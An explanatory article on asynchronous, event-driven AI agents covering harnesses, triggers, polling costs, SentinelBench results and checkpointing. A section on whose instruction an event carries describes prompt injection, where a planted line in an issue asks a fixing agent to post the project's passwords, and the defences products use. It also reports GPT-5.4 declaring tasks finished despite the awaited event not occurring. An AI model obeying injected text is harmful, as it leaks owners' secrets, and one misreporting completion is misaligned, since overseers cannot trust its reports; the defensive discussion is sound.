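# Asynchronous, event-driven AI agents that work for hours or days

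## What it means for an agent to work asynchronously

An asynchronous AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task while the person who requested it does something else. A developer gives it a bug report in the evening and finds a proposed fix the next morning. A tenant asks it to look for flats within a budget and hears from it three weeks later. Some of these agents start without a message from anyone, for example when a test fails or at a scheduled time. Many stop partway through a task to wait for an answer and continue when it arrives. Software companies began selling such agents to programmers in 2025, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Meta were offering them to the general public.

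### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), when Anthropic first let developers build on its Claude models in 2023, the models only returned one reply to each request, and the developer's own program controlled what happened next.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model cannot open a file or send an email itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the tool call, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model responds without a tool call or the harness stops it.

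The harness also controls what text the model sees, so it affects behaviour that an observer might attribute to the model alone. Instructions, tool calls and results must all fit into the context window, which limits how much text a model can take into account at one time. Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills up, and that models perform worse well before it is full. Anthropic's engineers found that agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as they neared the end of the window, so they built context resets into the harness. The next model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, and the resets were no longer needed.

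Agents that write code also need somewhere to run it, such as a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, usually a container or virtual machine, that keeps mistakes from reaching the owner's other systems and passwords.

A session is one continuing piece of agent work under one identifier. It may outlast many context windows and processes (running programs). In Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, the session is a log kept outside the running process. The system appends every model call, tool call and result to this log. In the older and still common design, the harness and the agent's files share one container, so if the container crashes, the run ends.

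### Four properties that often come together

An agent can be asynchronous, event-driven, long-running or persistent without being any of the others. People use the four terms almost interchangeably because commercial agents tend to be several of these at once.

An agent works asynchronously when the requester does not wait for it. In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a routine he calls "fire-and-forget". He sends a question about software, sometimes from his phone, to an agent on a server, which writes and runs experiments. He checks back about ten minutes later. The result is a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a code repository that a person can accept or reject. Willison starts the run himself, it takes only minutes, and the agent's state can be discarded once the pull request exists.

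An agent is event-driven when something other than a live user starts or wakes it. Suppose an engineer submits a change and stays at the screen to see whether the automatic tests pass. The tests fail, which starts an agent, and ninety seconds later the agent posts a diagnosis and its container disappears. The agent was event-driven, since nobody asked it for anything, but the engineer still waited for its diagnosis.

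A long-running agent spends a lot of time actively working. For example, a developer might spend six hours at a terminal with an agent, moving a large program from one framework to another and correcting the agent as it goes. The developer starts the work and follows every step, and if the laptop crashes, the agent's state is lost.

Persistence means that an agent's state outlives the process running it. For example, a chat assistant might answer in twenty seconds while its user watches, then reload the same conversation on a different server a week later. That assistant is persistent but has none of the other properties on the list.

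Published sources don't always follow these distinctions. Osmani counts three meanings of "long-running": reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent whose identity and memories outlast any one task. A process that runs for days may be a monitoring service that is idle most of that time. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft, also applies the term to agents that mostly wait. OpenHands, which sells a platform for "background agents", describes them in its guide *How to Use Background Agents to Offload Coding Tasks Asynchronously*. These agents are asynchronous by definition but not necessarily event-driven, since a person can start one by hand.

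The separation matters because the problems differ, and solving one does little for the others. A requester who has left cannot correct the agent's mistakes as it works, so the agent has to return something a person can check afterwards. If an event starts the agent, someone must have decided beforehand which events should do so. Hours of active work overflow the context window, and saved state can be out of date by the time anyone loads it. A team building "a long-running agent" may have any of these problems in mind.

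### One task, from Monday to Wednesday

In a hypothetical example, a developer at an online shop assigns an agent an issue (an entry in the team's list of work) on Monday at 17:00. The task is to let customers save a second delivery address. The agent reads the code, drafts a solution, and at 17:40 asks whether customers may use the new address for orders already awaiting dispatch, which the issue doesn't specify. The developer has gone home and answers on Tuesday at 09:10. The agent finishes the code and at 10:00 requests approval for a database migration, a change to the structure of the shop's live database that will add a table for the new addresses. The engineer responsible for the database approves the migration on Wednesday at 15:00. The agent runs it, checks the result and closes the issue at 15:10.

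| Period | What happens | Agent works | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 17:00 to 17:40 | Reads the code, drafts a solution, asks a question | 40 min | |
| Mon 17:40 to Tue 09:10 | The question waits for the developer | | 15 h 30 min |
| Tue 09:10 to 10:00 | Finishes the code, requests approval | 50 min | |
| Tue 10:00 to Wed 15:00 | The request waits for the database engineer | | 29 h |
| Wed 15:00 to 15:10 | Runs the migration, closes the issue | 10 min | |
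| Total | | 100 min | 44 h 30 min |

Active time is the time an agent spends working, here 100 minutes. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of the task to its end, here 46 hours 10 minutes (2,770 minutes). The agent therefore works for about 3.6% of the elapsed time.

A faster model would hardly change the elapsed time, which depends mostly on when people are available. At twice the speed, the agent would ask its question at 17:20 on Monday and request approval at 09:35 on Tuesday. If both people still replied when they did, the task would end at 15:05 on Wednesday, with half the active time but only five minutes less elapsed time. The agent's speed matters mainly when it lets a message reach someone before they leave. If the developer were still at the desk at 17:20, the answer would come that evening, and the agent could send its approval request to the database engineer before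 Tuesday's working day began.

The agent in this example is asynchronous, event-driven and persistent, but it is long-running only if you count the time it spends waiting. A process could sit idle in memory for 29 hours, but idle machines cost money and servers restart, so engineers normally save a checkpoint and shut the process down.

### Why METR's time horizon is a different quantity

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, expressed as the hours a skilled human would need to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly states that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone.

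METR arrives at the number in steps. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses estimates. It then lets an agent attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. Writing *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

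P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

where *a* reflects the ability of the model and *b* how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half where a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter.

The formula does not include the agent's own running time, which METR does not report because it depends heavily on who hosts the model and how. METR does note that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon will not necessarily succeed at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest.

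Suppose a skilled contractor would need five hours to do the programming in the delivery-address task. On METR's scale, it would be a five-hour task, even though the agent worked for 100 minutes and the task took 46 hours from start to finish. If the database engineer had taken a week to reply, the task would have taken days longer without being any more difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no waiting for colleagues, so a high score on them is no evidence of how well an agent handles a late reply.

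How long an agent runs can also differ from its time horizon in practice. Osmani cites internal tests at Anthropic in autumn 2025 in which a Claude Sonnet model coded on its own for more than 30 hours, when METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies. But METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and a day of agent work may well consist of many short pieces.

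Maldaner and colleagues report that the 50% horizon of the leading models rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

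The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from about 7 to 37. Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

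### From coding agents to personal agents

Programmers got asynchronous agents first, partly because a team that already reviews its members' pull requests can review an agent's in the same way. OpenAI launched its coding tool Codex in May 2025, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). That November, Willison named four prominent fire-and-forget services: OpenAI's Codex Cloud, Anthropic's Claude Code for web, Google's Jules and the coding agent in GitHub's Copilot. He was sending them two or three research projects a day.

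One of Willison's projects shows why it helps to have the requester present. He wanted a Python library, partly written in C, to work inside Pyodide, a version of Python built on the portable code format WebAssembly. The first attempt failed because the agent had no internet access, so he ran the task again on his own laptop. The agent gave up halfway, reporting that a necessary step would take too long, and Willison told it to go ahead anyway. It then hit a second obstacle, he suggested a way around it, and the agent succeeded. Willison was at the keyboard, so he could end each of these stops by typing a sentence, but an agent that stops at 17:40 with nobody there may sit idle overnight each time.

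Those services mostly waited for a person to send them a task. The next step was to let schedules and other software send tasks too. OpenHands lists the usual triggers as a GitHub issue assignment, a label on a ticket, a mention in Slack, a fixed schedule, and a failed build. Its guide also includes one of the few usage figures for such systems. Spotify's internal agent Honk, which applies code changes across thousands of repositories, had more than 1,500 merged pull requests when the company first wrote about it.

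In 2026 the companies also began renting out the infrastructure for running such agents. Anthropic launched Managed Agents in early April, and later that month Google presented a platform whose agents, it said, can "run autonomously for days at a time". Google's example, as Osmani reports it, was a week-long sequence of sales messages. Most of that week must be spent waiting for prospects to reply. Anthropic names the software company Notion as a customer. Notion's users assign work to Claude from a task board, dozens of tasks run in parallel, and the results return to the workspace for review. Notion's team says an early prototype cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes. That comparison covers only active time, and a finished draft may still wait a day for review.

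The personal agents of late 2026 extend the pattern beyond programming. OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. At first only higher-priced plans included Dots. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers after what it described as efficiency gains. An agent that is always available can use a lot of computing power, and OpenAI now sends many of the Dots' tasks to cheaper models.

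Muse, Meta's rival to OpenAI's Dots, is free to use. Meta plans to make money from it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Platformer's Casey Newton briefly tried a Dot, which declined a radio interview that clashed with his calendar and answered a bookkeeper's questions.

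OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes "ongoing responsibilities" rather than tasks like the Monday issue. A Dot may notice that a television the user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. One could work out the active and elapsed time of the refund, but elapsed time isn't a useful measure of watching for such opportunities, because the watching has no end.

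### Training in a world that stands still

Developers usually train agents under very different conditions. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, it typically works through episodes in which the environment changes only when the agent acts, and time is measured only in the agent's own steps. If the delivery-address task were set up this way, the developer's answer would arrive one step after the question, and the code and database would not change in the meantime. The agent would get no practice in leaving something alone, or in checking what changed while it was away. Some newer environments add a simulated clock for this reason.

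Maldaner and colleagues describe the same assumption in ordinary agent work, that meaningful changes come only from the agent's own actions. The assumption works for rewriting a large program in one sitting, but not for buying concert tickets that are not yet on sale, because reloading the page will not make the sale start sooner. The researchers observe that agents in that position either reload the page over and over or give up after a few tries.

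They tested this on simulated websites that change on a script, regardless of what the agent does. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the awaited event never comes, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the task ends, by default after ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 70% of these when given a simple tool for sleeping a set number of seconds. In some of the failures, it reported that the event had not happened but declared the task finished anyway. The same model passed at least 95% when the harness watched the page and called it only when there were new changes. Stopping early was therefore not a fixed trait of the model, but the experiment did not vary how the models were trained, so it does not show whether static training environments caused the behavior.

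## How events start an agent or wake it

A trigger is a rule that starts or wakes an agent when a given event occurs. The person setting it up chooses a kind of event, often a filter to narrow it, and a prompt for the agent to carry out each time. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced such rules, called "automations", for the company's coding agent in June 2026. Anthropic renamed its version for Claude Code from "routines" to "scheduled tasks", a confusing name because a task can run without a schedule.

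### Kinds of trigger

On GitHub, a user can assign an issue to Copilot much as they would to a colleague, by picking it from the issue's list of possible assignees. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot then creates a branch for its changes, opens a draft pull request linked to the issue and starts a session. GitHub sends it the issue's title and description, the comments so far and any extra instructions from the person assigning it. Copilot doesn't receive comments added to the issue later. If the developer in the delivery-address example had commented "at most two addresses per customer" on the issue ten minutes after assigning it, Copilot would have continued without that instruction. GitHub tells users to put such additions on the pull request instead.

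People can call an agent from inside a conversation by mentioning it, for example by writing @copilot in a pull request comment. Since August 2026, a comment can also start an automation if it contains text that the automation's creator chose, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026).

A webhook is a message that one service sends to another over the web when something happens. Anthropic can give a scheduled task its own web address and secret token. A company's monitoring tool might send an alert to that address when errors pass a threshold, and the agent would then look for the cause in recent code changes and draft a fix.

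A schedule starts an agent based only on the time. GitHub offers hourly, daily and weekly runs. Anthropic rejects schedules that run more than once an hour. It also warns that a task set for 9:00 may start several minutes late, and suggests a time such as 9:07 instead. Anthropic's cloud tasks run even when the user's computer is off, but its local tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

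Some events happen without any service sending a notification, so the agent, or a program working for it, has to check for them repeatedly. For example, a user may want to know when a share price passes $500 or a certain song appears in a feed.

### From a failed build to the model's context

Claude Code has a feature called channels, which passes outside events into a session that is already open. Anthropic's documentation uses a failed build as its example:

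1. A build server finds that the code no longer compiles. It sends a web request containing "build failed on main" and a link to a small program on the developer's machine.
2. If its author has built in a check on senders, the program compares the sender with a list of permitted ones and discards the message if there is no match.
3. The program hands the text to Claude Code, which puts it in a queue.
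4. When the model is free, Claude Code adds the text to the context window inside a tag that names the channel it came from. The developer sees a one-line summary in the terminal.
5. The model reads the text and chooses an action, such as opening the build log.

The event finally reaches the model as ordinary text. That text shows who sent the event and when only if one of the programs that handled it added those details.

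Claude Code doesn't acknowledge events, so the small program that sends one can confirm that its message left, but not that the model read it. If the session hasn't loaded the channel, or the organisation's policy blocks it, Claude Code discards the event without reporting an error. By contrast, when Copilot picks up a comment, an eyes emoji appears on the comment and a "started work" entry appears in the pull request's history.

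### New sessions, old sessions and turns already under way

An event can start a new session, wake an existing one, or reach an agent while it is working. Anthropic's GitHub triggers always start a new session, which gets a fresh copy of the code and the saved prompt but has no memory of the previous run. The prompt therefore has to explain the whole task, including what counts as success.

Waking an agent means delivering the event to an existing session. A channel does this, so a failed build can reach an agent that still has the relevant files in its context. But Anthropic delivers channel events only while the session is open, so if a developer closes the terminal in the evening, the session misses any events that arrive overnight. Copilot falls between starting and waking an agent. A comment on a pull request starts a new session, but Copilot keeps the context from earlier sessions on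 the same pull request, so the commenter appears to be dealing with the same agent.

When a message arrives while the agent is working, the harness controls when the agent receives it. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, a user can send a running Copilot session a new instruction, and Copilot acts on it after its current tool call. Claude Code waits until the next turn to deliver channel events and prompts scheduled within a session. A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a message and handing control back.

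The two rules can lead to very different delays. Say an agent is five minutes into a 20-minute test run, with another half hour of work to do after the test before its turn ends. A correction would reach it after 15 minutes under the first rule and after 45 under the second. Neither is fast enough for an emergency, and GitHub provides a separate button that stops the session and keeps any changes already pushed.

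### Lost, repeated, late and out of order

Webhooks can fail silently. GitHub's guidance for Enterprise Server, its self-hosted version, gives the receiver 30 seconds to respond before GitHub counts the delivery as failed. Hookdeck's *Guide to GitHub Webhooks Features and Best Practices* puts the limit at 10 seconds and adds that GitHub does not retry automatically, though someone can resend the message manually. Anthropic also limits how many GitHub events a task can receive per hour and drops any beyond that limit.

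An agent usually needs minutes, so a receiver that waits for it to finish before answering will miss either deadline. GitHub advises receivers to answer at once, queue the message and process it later. Without a queue, the sender may record a failure while the agent is still running. If an engineer then resends the message, a second agent starts on the same job.

A sender can't guarantee that an event is delivered exactly once. If no reply comes back, either the event or the reply may have been lost. Retrying will therefore sometimes deliver an event twice, but without retries some events would never arrive. The receiver can guard against duplicates by recording the identifier of each event it has handled and ignoring repeats. Duplicates also do less harm if the agent's actions are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting an issue's label to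 "bug" is idempotent, but posting a comment is not. Approvals also need protection from duplicates, since one approval delivered twice could let through two actions.

A nightly run can catch events that a webhook missed. Anthropic lets one task combine a schedule with a GitHub trigger, so a review agent can react to each new pull request and also go through all of them at night. The nightly agent then needs a way to recognise pull requests that were already reviewed, or the nightly run becomes another source of duplicate reviews.

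By the time an agent reads that a build failed, someone may have already fixed it. Events can also arrive out of order. Suppose a build fails at 10:00, a developer fixes the code, and the next build passes at 10:05. If the failure message is delayed by ten minutes, it reaches the agent after the success message. Claude Code processes channel events in the order they arrive, so it would handle the outdated failure last. When a failure message arrives, the agent should check the current state of the build before changing anything.

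Two events can also wake two copies of the same agent. Suppose a developer updates a pull request at 10:00 and again at 10:02 to fix a typo. Anthropic starts a separate session for each update. Both agents read almost the same code, find the same bug and may propose different fixes. One remedy is a lock. Before acting, a session records in a shared place that it has taken the pull request, and any other session that finds the record stops. The lock needs an expiry time so that a crashed session doesn't hold it forever.

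Another remedy is to send all events about one pull request to a single session. Channels make this easy, and if several events arrive while Claude is busy, it receives them together. It can then see that the 10:02 correction replaced the 10:00 version. This is slower because one session handles everything in turn. Anthropic recommends separate sessions for unrelated streams of events.

An agent's own output can also be an event. An agent that responds to new code in a pull request by adding more code could trigger itself again. GitHub interrupts one such chain by default, because its automatic workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person with write access (permission to change the repository) approves them.

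A list of finished runs may not show any of this. Anthropic marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent could not do the task in the prompt. Someone has to open the transcript to find out whether the agent did the task.

### Whose instruction an event carries

A stranger might report a crash in a public software project and add, halfway down the report, that whoever fixes it should first copy the project's passwords into a comment. If a maintainer skims the report and assigns it to an agent, the maintainer has given the stranger's text to an agent with access that the stranger lacks. Security engineers call this kind of attack prompt injection, in which text that the agent was supposed to treat as information acts as an instruction. In its security principles for agents, GitHub raises the underlying question of who gives the directive when someone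 assigns an issue to Copilot.

Products mostly keep strangers from triggering agents by checking who caused the event. Copilot responds to pull request comments only from people with write access. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, automations also ignore events from people without write access unless the automation's creator opts in, which is possible only after a separate setting is changed. Automations don't run in public repositories, which keeps most strangers away from them.

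These checks do not verify who wrote the text the agent reads. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, Copilot receives the description and every existing comment, whoever wrote them. The maintainer was allowed to start the work, but may not have read or endorsed all of that text.

Chat raises a similar problem, so Anthropic tells developers to check who sent a message, not just which chat room it came from. Otherwise, any member of an approved group could send text to Claude. For Telegram and Discord, the owner first messages the bot, receives a code and approves it inside Claude Code, which adds the owner to the list of permitted senders. Some channels also forward Claude's permission requests to the chat, and anyone who can reply there can approve a command on the owner's machine. Adding someone to the list can therefore let them approve commands as well as send messages.

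For scheduled tasks, Anthropic also gives text more or less authority depending on how it reached the agent. Claude treats the saved prompt as its assignment because an authorised session on the owner's account stored it in advance. The prompt does not count as consent to particular actions during the run, since nobody is giving it live. Text that arrives with a webhook has even less authority. Anthropic wraps it in a label that marks it as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. An owner who wants alerts investigated must therefore include something like "investigate the alert in the attached message" in the saved prompt. Someone who steals the webhook's token can start the task, but any text they send arrives as untrusted data.

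The label is a sensible precaution, but it is only text and works only if the model heeds it. Restricting the agent's tools gives firmer protection, because an agent without an email tool cannot email the passwords to anyone, however persuasive the stranger's report is. GitHub asks the creator of an automation to select its tools and confines the automation to one repository. Anthropic, by contrast, gives a new task all of the owner's connectors (links to services such as Slack), with permission to write as well as read, and the owner has to remove the ones the task doesn't need.

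The owner is also responsible for the results. Anything a Claude task does through Slack or GitHub appears under its owner's name. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve them. Without that rule, a developer could get around a requirement for a second reviewer by having an automation write the code and then approving it themselves.

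### How often to look

If no service sends a notification when the awaited event happens, the usual method is polling, which means checking at regular intervals. If an agent checks every *T* seconds and the event is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, the agent detects it after a delay of 0 to *T* seconds, or *T*/2 on average. A wait of *W* seconds requires *W*/*T* checks, so if each check costs *c*, the wait costs *cW*/*T*.

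Multiplying the average delay by the cost gives

(T/2) × (cW/T) = cW/2

which does not depend on *T*. Halving the delay therefore always doubles the cost. For a wait of one day, at an assumed five cents per check:

| Time between checks | Checks in a day | Cost | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | $432.00 | 5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | $72.00 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 144 | $7.20 | 5 minutes |
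| 1 hour | 24 | $1.20 | 30 minutes |

The best interval between checks depends on what a delay costs the user. If each hour of delay costs *d*, the total cost is cW/T + dT/2, which is smallest when T = √(2cW/d), with all times in hours. For news, if an hour's delay costs $10, the agent should check about every 29 minutes. For concert tickets, where an hour's delay might cost $1,000, it should check about every three minutes and spend roughly $24 a day. Anthropic's cloud schedules can't run that often because they are limited to once an hour.

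This assumes that every check uses the same number of tokens. If the agent keeps its earlier checks in the context window, the model has to process them again at every new check. At 2,000 tokens per check, 144 checks add up to 288,000 tokens if each starts with an empty context, but to about 21 million if each includes all the earlier ones.

In October 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* presented SentinelStep, a system that dealt with both problems. It estimates a suitable interval from the task, checking an inbox more often than a company's quarterly earnings, and then adjusts the interval over time. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and restores that state for each later one, so the context doesn't grow. The saved state includes the first observation, so the agent can tell, for example, when a post has gained 100 more likes.

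In early tests, SentinelStep made little difference on tasks of a minute or less, but it raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks. These percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the samples may have been small.

### SentinelBench

SentinelBench, which Maldaner and colleagues published in June 2026, is a larger test, with 100 tasks on 10 synthetic web applications, including an email client and a stock-trading site. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens. Another 38 require only watching, and the other 42 also require some action, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment.

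The researchers tried GPT-5.4, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5:9B, which is small enough to run locally. Each model had either the plain sleep tool or a wait-for-condition tool. The wait-for-condition tool takes a time limit and a description of the condition, such as "a new email to arrive", and returns when the condition holds or the time runs out.

| Model and tool | All tasks passed | Event never occurs | Watching only | Action needed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
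|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait | 75% | 95% | 92% | 50% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 70% | 76% | 60% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| GPT-4o, wait | 48% | 95% | 63% | 12% | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 100% | 53% | 14% | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, wait | 48% | 95% | 50% | 24% | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, sleep | 49% | 95% | 39% | 36% | $0.02 | 123.8 s |

The overall scores are a little misleading because an agent that never reported anything would pass all 20 tasks in which nothing happens. Those tasks account for 20 of GPT-4o's 46 passes with the sleep tool. On the 80 tasks with a real event, GPT-5.4 did about as well with the wait tool (56 passes) as with the sleep tool (54).

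The wait tool helped all three models on tasks that required only monitoring, but all three did better with the sleep tool on tasks that required action. The likely reason is that the wait tool monitors only the open page, so it can't detect an attachment inside a chat the agent hasn't opened. The study did not test this explanation.

The difference in the number of tool calls is much clearer. Agents with the sleep tool slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task, compared with 6 with the wait tool. It could have slept longer without reacting much more slowly. A ten-second interval adds an average delay of five seconds, but GPT-5.4 took a median of 42 seconds to react, so most of the delay must have come from elsewhere, such as the time the model needs to read the page and respond.

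The wait tool also polls, but it uses an ordinary program for most checks. Once a second, the program compares the page's text with an earlier copy. It calls the model only when it finds a change the model hasn't yet judged, and at first no more than once every ten seconds. On pages that change often, it gradually lengthens that gap to a minute. It also reloads the page every few minutes, in case the page doesn't update by itself. The cost therefore depends much more on how often the page changes than on how long the agent waits. Claude Code has a similar tool for files and logs, called Monitor. It runs a script in the background and passes each line of output to Claude. Anthropic says this is often cheaper and quicker than repeating a prompt at intervals.

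The researchers then stretched the tasks from 10 minutes to as long as 40 and tested GPT-5.4 again. With the sleep tool, it passed 56% of the tasks at a median cost of $4.65, though one task cost $31.15. With the wait tool, it passed 69% at a median cost of $0.48. The cost had risen fourfold with the sleep tool, in line with the formula for a fixed interval, but had only doubled with the wait tool.

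In most failures with the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 ended the task before the event happened. Each time the model wakes, it has to decide again whether to continue. If it had, hypothetically, a 1% chance of giving up at each check, it would get through 20 checks 82% of the time but 80 checks only 45% of the time. This suggests why frequent checking could be both expensive and unreliable. With the wait tool, the model makes this decision far less often. Failures with the wait tool more often came from missing the event and watching until time ran out.

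Almost all conditions in SentinelBench stay true once met, so an agent that checks late can still pass. An email, for example, remains in the inbox. But a share price may fall below $500 for only one minute, and an agent that polls every ten minutes has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the drop.

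## Stopping and restarting a run without losing or repeating work

On Tuesday at 10:00, the agent in the delivery-address example requests approval for its database migration, and the engineer replies 29 hours later. The harness shuts down in the meantime, so a new process has to resume the run from saved records without redoing Tuesday's work or running the migration twice.

### What a paused agent consists of

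The saved records must include the conversation with its tool calls and results, the files the agent was editing, the point the task had reached, and the limits on what the agent may do. They do not need to include the language model, because it keeps no memory between calls. When the run restarts, the harness can send the saved text to any copy of the model.

In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, each checkpoint contains the agent's messages, the state of its processes, its tool descriptions, its permissions, and any actions the model has requested that have not happened yet. Checkpoints do not include the state of outside services. Restoring one keeps the existing records of outside effects, so returning an agent to Tuesday's state does not erase the record of an email it sent on Wednesday.

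According to Anthropic, when a Claude Managed Agents session pauses, it logs the tool call that needs confirmation and then logs that it is idle. Anthropic stores the conversation history, the state of the sandbox and the agent's outputs on its own servers, according to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*. OpenAI also separates the session from the machine. According to its *Sandbox lifecycle*, a session can outlive its environment, but customers who host the environment themselves manage its files. If such a customer deletes the machine, the conversation is kept but unfinished code may be lost.

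### Saving checkpoints

The most direct way to make a run restartable is to save the program's state at intervals. LangGraph, a popular framework (a library for building agents), works this way, as Khan describes in *Resume Means Resume* (2026). The developer divides the agent's work into steps, and the framework saves a checkpoint as the run moves from step to step. For the migration, the sequence would be:

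1. The agent finishes the code. The framework writes the program's current values, such as the conversation and the name of the next step, to a database.
2. The next step asks for approval. The framework records that the run is waiting, and the process ends.
3. The engineer approves. A new process loads the latest checkpoint, passes the answer to the waiting step and continues from there.

A checkpoint restores only what the program saved in it. If the last checkpoint was saved at 09:10 and the process crashes at 09:45, the agent may have to repeat 35 minutes of work. Restoring the checkpoint also does not restart a test server that was running in the sandbox, and edited files can be recovered only if something else saved them.

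### Replaying an event log

Durable execution rebuilds a run's state instead of loading it. Temporal, a company that sells software for long-running processes, does this by keeping a complete, ordered log of each run and rerunning the program's code against it. Developers put the order of the steps in a "workflow" and everything that interacts with the outside world, including calls to a language model, in "activities".

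Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The program finds the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. Suppose the process running it, called a worker, crashes just after the 30 minutes are over:

1. Temporal notices that the worker has stopped responding, by default after ten seconds, and makes the work available to another worker.
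2. The new worker fetches the log and runs the code from the first line, with the original order as input.
3. When the code requests the distance, the worker takes the answer from the log and does not look it up again.
4. When the code starts the timer, the log shows that the timer has already finished, so the worker doesn't wait another 30 minutes.
5. When the code requests the bill, the log contains no matching entry. The worker now sends the bill for real, and the run continues normally.

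Replaying a run from its log works only if the code is deterministic, meaning that it issues the same requests in the same order given the same input and history. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is at least 50. If the first run draws 84 and starts a timer, but the replay draws 14 and skips it, the code no longer matches the log and the replay cannot continue. Changing the workflow code during a long pause can cause the same mismatch, which is one reason Temporal offers versioning tools.

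A language model's replies also vary, but this causes no problem here because Temporal records each reply once and reuses it during replay, so the model does not have to repeat earlier work. However, the log holds only the results of activities, not the state of the machine they ran on. If an activity started a test server, replay returns the recorded message that the server started but does not restart the server.

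### Snapshotting the sandbox

A snapshot copies the sandbox itself. Some tools copy only the files, so running programs have to restart. Others also copy the memory of running programs but don't coordinate this with the disk, so the memory and files may come from slightly different moments. *Planarian* (2026) therefore defines an agent's local state as a checkpoint of its processes together with a snapshot of its files. With both, a test server can continue from where it stopped, even though nobody wrote code to save its state.

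*DeltaBox* (2026) reports checkpoint times for two sandbox systems based on virtual machines. CubeSandbox took 0.84 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.64 seconds to restore one, while E2B took 1.07 and 0.42 seconds. Copying the files and then redoing the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore. Copying accounted for only 4% of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its actions. None of these delays matters before a 29-hour wait, but a second per save adds up for an agent that saves after every action.

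| Method | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The values the program last saved | Later work, and any files or running programs outside the checkpoint |
| Replay | The program's values and every recorded result | Files and running programs, and results that never reached the log |
| Sandbox snapshot | Files and, in a full snapshot, the memory of running programs | Later work, and anything kept outside the sandbox, such as a separate session log |

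A system can combine these methods, for example by keeping the conversation in a log and the files in a snapshot, but no combination of them can reverse an email or a payment.

### How Managed Agents recovers from a crash

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Managed Agents began with everything in one container. When a session froze, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. Engineers could have opened the container to investigate, but it often held users' data.

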